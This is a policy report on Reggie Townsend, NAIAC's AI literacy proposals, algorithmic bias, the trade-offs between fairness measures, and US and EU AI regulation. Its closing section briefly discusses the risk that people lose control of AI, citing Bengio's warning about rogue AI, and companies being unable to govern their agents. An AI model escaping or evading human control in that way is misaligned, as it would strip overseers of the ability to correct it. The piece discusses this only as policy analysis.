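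2. Model it on the Biden administration's campaign for digital equity, which aimed to get everyone online with the skills to use the internet. Government, companies and nonprofits would run it together, with a website and an app to list what was available.
3. Work through formal education. States would help schools and colleges to teach the subject, professional bodies for doctors, lawyers and social workers would add it to their licensing and training requirements, and unions would ask for it in contract negotiations.
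4. Pay for informal learning through libraries, museums, broadcasters and community groups. Some of this would have to happen offline, since about one in five US households had no internet at home.

The weakest part of NAIAC's proposal is its funding. NAIAC wanted federal agencies to open existing grants to AI literacy projects, and it proposed an AI Literacy Fund modelled on the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet access. The Universal Service Fund works because telecoms companies have to pay into it, but AI companies would have contributed to NAIAC's version voluntarily. As an alternative, NAIAC suggested asking Congress to raise revenue, but it named no sum and set no measure of success.

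It did acknowledge the risk in relying on companies, noting that much existing digital training teaches people to use the sponsor's own tools. It therefore asked companies to support programmes that were not tied to a product.

The paper's status is unclear. Its title page says "Recommendations" and NIST files it as a recommendation, but a disclaimer at the end says it "does not offer formal recommendations" and does not represent the full committee.

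### Does knowing more about AI make people trust it?

Townsend told the Brookings audience that getting more involved and informed might ease the alarm people feel when they first learn about AI's harms. NAIAC made the same argument more confidently, writing that research links a stronger understanding of AI to a more positive outlook, but it cited no source for that statement. It also suggested that a lack of AI literacy might be one reason the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023.

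A lack of knowledge can hardly explain the rise in concern unless people had come to know less about AI, and the rise came in the months after ChatGPT's release, when Americans were hearing far more about AI than before. In the Pew Research Center survey behind the figures, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI. Hearing about AI is not the same as understanding it, but if a lack of knowledge were the cause, this group should have been the most reassured.

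Later research gives less support to the premise. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) compared people's knowledge of AI with their willingness to use it, using data from several countries and six further studies. People who knew less were usually more willing to use it. They did not think AI was more capable or ethical than others did, but they were more likely to find it magical, especially when it did something that seems to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. Vogel had told the Brookings audience that the aim was "demystifying AI", but the researchers warned companies that explaining AI could make it less attractive.

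These are mostly correlations, so they do not prove that a course in AI would put people off. But they count against the idea that fear of AI comes mainly from ignorance.

Knowledge might still make people more careful, which matters more for Townsend's fork. The best evidence NAIAC cited comes from a related subject. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) found that a short list of tips for spotting false news improved Americans' ability to tell false headlines from real ones by about a quarter, but had no measurable effect in a largely rural part of northern India. Brief teaching can therefore work, but it may be less effective in communities with less education or internet access, which are among those NAIAC most wanted to reach.

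Knowing more about AI can even mislead people who use it. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. They did better than people normally do without help but overestimated their scores by about four points, and those who knew more about AI judged their own scores less accurately. Those participants may have understood how the tool worked but been unable to tell when its answers were wrong.

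Whether teaching the public about AI protects them seems to depend on what they learn. Teaching people to use AI could leave them overconfident, while practice in catching its mistakes has a better chance of protecting them. People's attitudes toward AI are a poor measure of success in either case, because some who come to understand it will trust it less, and they may be right to.

### From understanding to adoption

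The version that NAIAC prepared for Trump in January 2025 still called for a national campaign and mentioned women and underrepresented communities, but the reason for the campaign had changed. In 2023 the committee had worried that people could not make informed choices about AI. In 2025 it began by stating that a lack of literacy and fear of AI "are significant barriers to its wide-scale adoption".

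The definition of AI literacy had also changed, and now covered "both familiarity with and adoption of AI by average Americans". Under that wording, a nurse who understands an AI tool well and decides against using it is less literate than a colleague who uses it without thinking. This makes a measure of understanding more like a sales target. It also conflicts with Townsend's fork example, since understanding electricity includes knowing when to leave it alone.

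The committee dropped the AI Literacy Fund and the role for unions from the literacy section. It instead proposed a White House summit, basic classes and certificates in AI, and free public materials, perhaps paid for by expanding an existing federal programme for digital skills. Gonzales said the aim was "simply to raise curiosity and hopefully to lower fear", according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*.

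The committee was plainly trying to suit Trump, its new reader, and used footnotes to tie its proposals to orders from his first term. It went too far when it told him that he had signed its founding law in December 2019. He had actually vetoed the defence bill containing that law in December 2020, for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him.

### What came of it

NAIAC had to ask again after 14 months, which suggests that nobody had launched the campaign. The closest proposal in Congress was the AI Literacy Act, which Representatives Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, and Larry Bucshon, a Republican, introduced in December 2023. It would have opened federal digital equity grants to AI literacy, much as NAIAC had suggested the month before. The aide who had questioned Townsend at Brookings worked for Blunt Rochester, so the two groups knew of each other's interest, but this doesn't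 show that he or NAIAC inspired the bill. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A few months later, the Trump administration began cancelling the digital equity grants, which NAIAC had used as the model for its campaign.

In April 2025 Trump signed an order on AI education that created a White House task force, a national AI competition for students, and partnerships with companies to produce teaching materials for schools. The order overlaps with NAIAC's third recommendation, though again this does not prove that the committee influenced it. It focused mainly on schoolchildren and their teachers. Gonzales had complained at Brookings that schools and doctoral students already got most of the attention, and that workers were missing from the discussion.

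NAIAC had also asked Trump for more money for the AI Safety Institute, which then had a budget of about $10 million a year. In 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the institute's partner consortium, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Some of the work continued in the consortium's new groups, which cover testing, bias, and chemical and biological security. The change of name was still a clear sign that the administration did not share the committee's priorities.

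The committee still formally exists. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a page last updated in July 2026 and unchanged as of November, invites nominations and says that members may have to advise on topics in Trump's AI Action Plan, but it lists no meetings or members.

Trump has meanwhile turned to a different body for advice. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The mandate Congress gave NAIAC covers both subjects.

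## The laws and standards Townsend wants, and the risks he puts first

Townsend set out most of his policy views in the statement he submitted to the Senate on 1 November 2023. Four senators held nine private forums on AI that autumn, and he attended the one on high-impact uses such as lending and medicine. According to SAS, he had gone to the White House on 30 October to watch President Biden sign the executive order on AI. His statement lists ideas for senators to consider on AI literacy, inclusion and "demonstrable trustworthiness", but it does not include a draft law.

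### People as a single point of failure

Engineers call a part a single point of failure if the whole system stops when that part breaks. Townsend applies the phrase to the people who build AI. He thinks most of them act in good faith, but "impact disregards intention", and a team with a narrow range of experience may harm people it never considered. He proposed three remedies:

- Involve people who know the field, from a wide range of backgrounds, before anyone applies AI in health, finance or law enforcement.
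- Fund the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data, so that building AI costs less.
- Encourage more routes into AI work, including routes for people without technical training.

He did not say who would choose the participants or whether they could stop a project, so a hospital could consult a patients' group and then ignore it.

A case from American hospitals shows what outsiders might contribute. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that selected patients for extra care. It ranked them by the predicted cost of their care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. The tool did not use race, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access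 to care. As a result, the tool gave them lower scores.

Among the patients the tool selected automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers calculated that if the tool had treated equally sick people alike, Black patients' share of this group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and this version reduced the disparity in illness by 84%.

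The original tool would have passed an obvious test of whether its cost predictions were fair, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The mistake was to treat cost as a measure of need. A nurse or patient who knew why some sick people spend little on care might have noticed it. This supports Townsend's case for involving such people early, although in this instance researchers with access to the records found the problem after hospitals had adopted the tool.

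### Why he does not try to eliminate bias

Townsend does not expect anyone to produce unbiased data. "Bias exists because humans exist," he told Techzine in 2025. He said much the same to CIO&Leader, adding that technologists should flag biases that could do harm in a model's intended use, so that someone can reduce them. He told Axios that SAS helps customers find variables in their data that might lead to bias. Finding those variables would not have been enough for the hospitals, because their problem was the outcome the tool predicted.

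He also says that some bias is good, such as medical treatment that takes account of women's biological needs. This stretches the word to cover differences in treatment that help patients, and a company that uses one term for both helpful and harmful differences could more easily excuse the harmful ones.

Townsend thinks how often organizations should check their AI depends on how they use it. He told CIO&Leader that lenders should check their loan models routinely and health care providers more frequently, but a construction company "maybe not". By his own rule that risk depends on the use case, a construction company that uses AI to hire should check it as carefully as anyone.

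Townsend is cautious about synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. He told Techzine that it can fill gaps in clinical trials that cannot find enough participants, but that an AI system trained on AI-generated data may develop new biases. He told Singh that AI also carries the biases of the Global North, because poorer countries and many of their languages are largely missing from the training data.

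Measures of fairness can also conflict, which is a harder problem. Jon Kleinberg, who later served on NAIAC with Townsend, proved in 2016 with Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan that a risk score generally cannot satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions a year later.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients should stay in after surgery:

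| | 1,000 older patients | 1,000 younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Will have a complication | 500 | 200 |
| Model keeps in | 500 | 200 |
| Kept in and have a complication | 400 | 160 |
| Kept in needlessly | 100 | 40 |

In each group, the model catches 80% of complications and is right about 80% of the patients it keeps in, so it treats the groups equally by those two measures. But among patients who would have been fine, it keeps in 20% of the older ones (100 of 500) and only 5% of the younger ones (40 of 800).

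More generally, let *p* be the share of a group who will have a complication, *c* the share of complications the model catches and *v* the share of its decisions to keep someone in that are right. The share of healthy patients it keeps in needlessly is then

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *c*.

If *c* and *v* are the same for both groups and *p* is not, the result must differ unless the model makes no needless decisions. The hospital can even out needless stays between the groups only by giving up equality on another measure. Townsend asks for tools that detect bias but does not say which measure should come first. That choice depends on which mistake does more harm, and patients have a strong claim to help decide that.

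### Standards, labels and existing law

In the Senate statement, Townsend asked the government for standards that are "simple, yet robust". They would require ways to detect bias, explain results, audit decisions and monitor models. At a minimum, they would cover the training data, the people and process behind a model, its intended use and its audience. Providers would look for bias while preparing data, while building the model and for as long as anyone uses it. Audit reports would show, in language ordinary readers can understand, whether a model had exceeded its intended use or performed badly.

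Model cards would serve as AI's version of food labels. Food labels work because the law sets what they must show and officials can act against a company that prints false ones. Townsend did not say whether his standards should be compulsory, who would do the audits or what would happen to a product that failed. This matters because a voluntary standard would not stop banks from letting AI make key credit decisions by itself, which they expect it to do even where they cannot explain those decisions, according to SAS's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026).

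At the Brookings Institution in April 2023, Townsend said that although AI was new, many of its harms were not, and that officials should see how current laws apply before writing many new ones. He warned that hasty rules could do as much damage as the harms they were meant to prevent. Lending law supports his point. Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give people the main reasons for refusing them a loan. This applies whether a clerk or a model makes the decision, so a bank that cannot explain its model's refusals already has a legal problem.

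However, the argument depends on enforcement. Townsend's remark about impact and intention is close to the US civil rights doctrine of "disparate impact", under which a practice that harms one group without good reason can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. This is how most biased models would break the law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. People can still sue under some civil rights laws, but a rejected applicant seldom has the data to prove a pattern.

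The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which ran the forums, reached conclusions similar to Townsend's in its 2024 roadmap. It wanted existing law to apply consistently to AI, new legislation to fill any gaps, and requirements such as testing or explainability for particular high-risk uses. It also backed a bill to establish the research resource he had asked for, but that Congress ended without passing it. More than 150 experts took part in the forums, so the similarity does not show that he influenced the senators.

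At Brookings, Townsend used another comparison with electricity to discuss international rules. Countries have different wall sockets, but a traveller with a converter can still plug in a computer and read email. He wanted similar "loosely coupled standards" for AI, and said countries should work on them even with governments whose values they do not fully share.

The comparison works for documentation, because two countries could accept the same model card or test results and save companies from doing the work twice. It works less well when countries disagree about what to allow. For example, the EU bans most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions at work, while US federal law does not, and better documentation will not make those uses legal in the EU.

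### Europe, Washington and the states

Townsend has become somewhat more favourable to regulation. In March 2023 he told Axios that government should let innovation happen, keep a "watchful eye" on it and step in once a technology reached "critical mass". In predictions for 2026 published by SAS (2025), he expected companies to do more to govern themselves because government regulation remained inconsistent.

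By July 2026, in the podcast interview *Reggie Townsend*, Townsend was leaning towards the supporters of the EU's AI Act. He liked the law's attempt to anticipate whom AI might fail, and its requirement to tell people when content is synthetic, since they may otherwise be unable to tell whether footage of missiles falling is real. But he also said that regulating AI at its present speed is much harder than it sounds, and that it would be prudent to let things settle first. He seems to have meant that lawmakers should act now on harms they can foresee and wait on the rest.

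He supported his preference with surveys in which people trusted the EU more than the US or China to regulate AI effectively. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries did find this, with medians of 53% for the EU, 37% for the US and 27% for China. Townsend concluded that the EU was doing the job best, but the survey measured people's confidence rather than results, and most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect.

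Townsend's dates were mostly right. After his host said that the Act would become fully enforceable in December 2026, Townsend explained that the duties for high-risk AI had moved to December 2027. That date applies to uses such as credit scoring and hiring. He did not mention that AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. He also thought that the rules on synthetic content had moved to December 2026, but said he would have to check. That delay applies only to systems that were on the market before August 2026.

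SAS has an interest in the Act because it sells in Europe. Townsend said SAS was one of the first to sign the European Commission's AI Pact, a voluntary promise to apply some of the Act's principles early. When SAS signed in November 2024, it said it was joining more than 130 companies.

Townsend would like "if not a global standard, certainly a global understanding". He said his White House work had helped build the network for such an understanding, but that the effort had since "diminished a touch". He hoped the US would contribute more. He also wanted room for start-ups, which cannot adjust to each country's rules as easily as SAS can.

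Americans have meanwhile been arguing about whether states may regulate AI. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). That December, Trump signed an order threatening to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* reports that Colorado, Utah and Texas cut back their legislation, while California, New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft bill that would make those three states' approach federal law.

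Colorado's law was one of the closest American equivalents to the EU's rules on high-risk AI. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Elon Musk's company X.AI sued to block the law in April, the Justice Department joined the case, and a court stopped enforcement within weeks. State lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement.

Townsend does not appear to have said publicly whether federal law should override state laws. In the July interview he mentioned New York and Colorado only as places whose rules SAS's software should help customers follow. His general wish for consistency does not settle the question, because Congress could achieve consistency either by giving everyone the same protection or by barring state AI laws without replacing them. The second option would leave a Coloradan wrongly turned down by an AI system with less protection.

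### How he ranks the risks

In his Senate statement, Townsend wrote that "doomsday AI predictions" distract people from harms that already occur in health care, public safety and banking, and that focusing on the "end of humanity" with "no evidence" further erodes trust. But he also wrote that it would be shortsighted to dismiss the concerns of so many AI experts. He said extreme threats should receive resources "based on how probable they are", while most of the effort goes to today's problems.

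He has taken a similar position elsewhere. In a talk for the Kenan Institute's *Dean's Speaker Series*, he rejected both a future in which computers do everything for people and one in which people are "subservient to droids". In Banking Exchange's *Industry Leader Believes the Promise of AI Is Worth the Pursuit*, he quoted the French philosopher Paul Virilio, who wrote that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck. People can build safer ships and write better rules after a shipwreck, but nobody could do that after human extinction, so waiting for evidence from accidents is much riskier with that threat.

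NAIAC was more careful than Townsend in what it said about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Its *Statement* (2023), issued the month before the Senate forum, has two sentences on the subject. The committee said that arguments about existential risk should not detract from dealing with existing risks or crowd out AI's benefits, but it did not say that the evidence was missing.

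The committee had heard a much stronger warning that August from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI. Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, told its working group on AI futures, "with great uncertainty", that people might lose control of AI in as little as five years. He expected misuse to threaten democracy and national security within one to three years. He asked for rapid and adaptable regulation, talks with China on common principles, and heavy spending on safety research, including classified work on defences against rogue AI.

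Bengio described the present harms of bias and discrimination as the better-established risks. He and Townsend also agreed on talking to countries with different values. They differed mainly on how much to do about a danger before anyone has seen it happen.

In May 2024 the committee came closer to including both concerns. NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) defined AI safety to include discrimination as well as chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and warned against focusing on any one of them. It called the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative" and asked the government to fund better research. It also reported that 86% of evaluations of generative AI tested what a system could do and neglected how people used it or how it affected society. Townsend was a committee member at the time but not one of the six named contributors, so the paper is weak evidence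 of his own view.

His rule for dividing resources also accounts for how likely a threat is but not how bad it would be. The NIST framework that SAS uses includes both. A 1 in 1,000 chance that AI kills all 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, which could justify spending a lot on an unlikely event. But nobody knows how to measure that chance, and multiplying a guess by 8 billion can make almost any precaution seem worthwhile. The money also has to reduce the risk, and it is easier to know how to fix a biased hospital tool than how to stop AI from killing everyone.

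Townsend does not appear to have changed his ranking of the risks since 2023. In the July 2026 interview, he still wanted the public to learn about AI without first assuming that "it's going to kill us" or that it will create a utopia. His long-term worry was that people would come to treat AI systems as infallible, like a god passing judgment, and stop using their own judgment. But he already treats loss of control as a practical problem, at least within a single business, since he advises a company to stop if it cannot govern its agents. Bengio feared the same failure on a far larger scale, and the earliest date he suggested for it, about August 2028, has not yet arrived.
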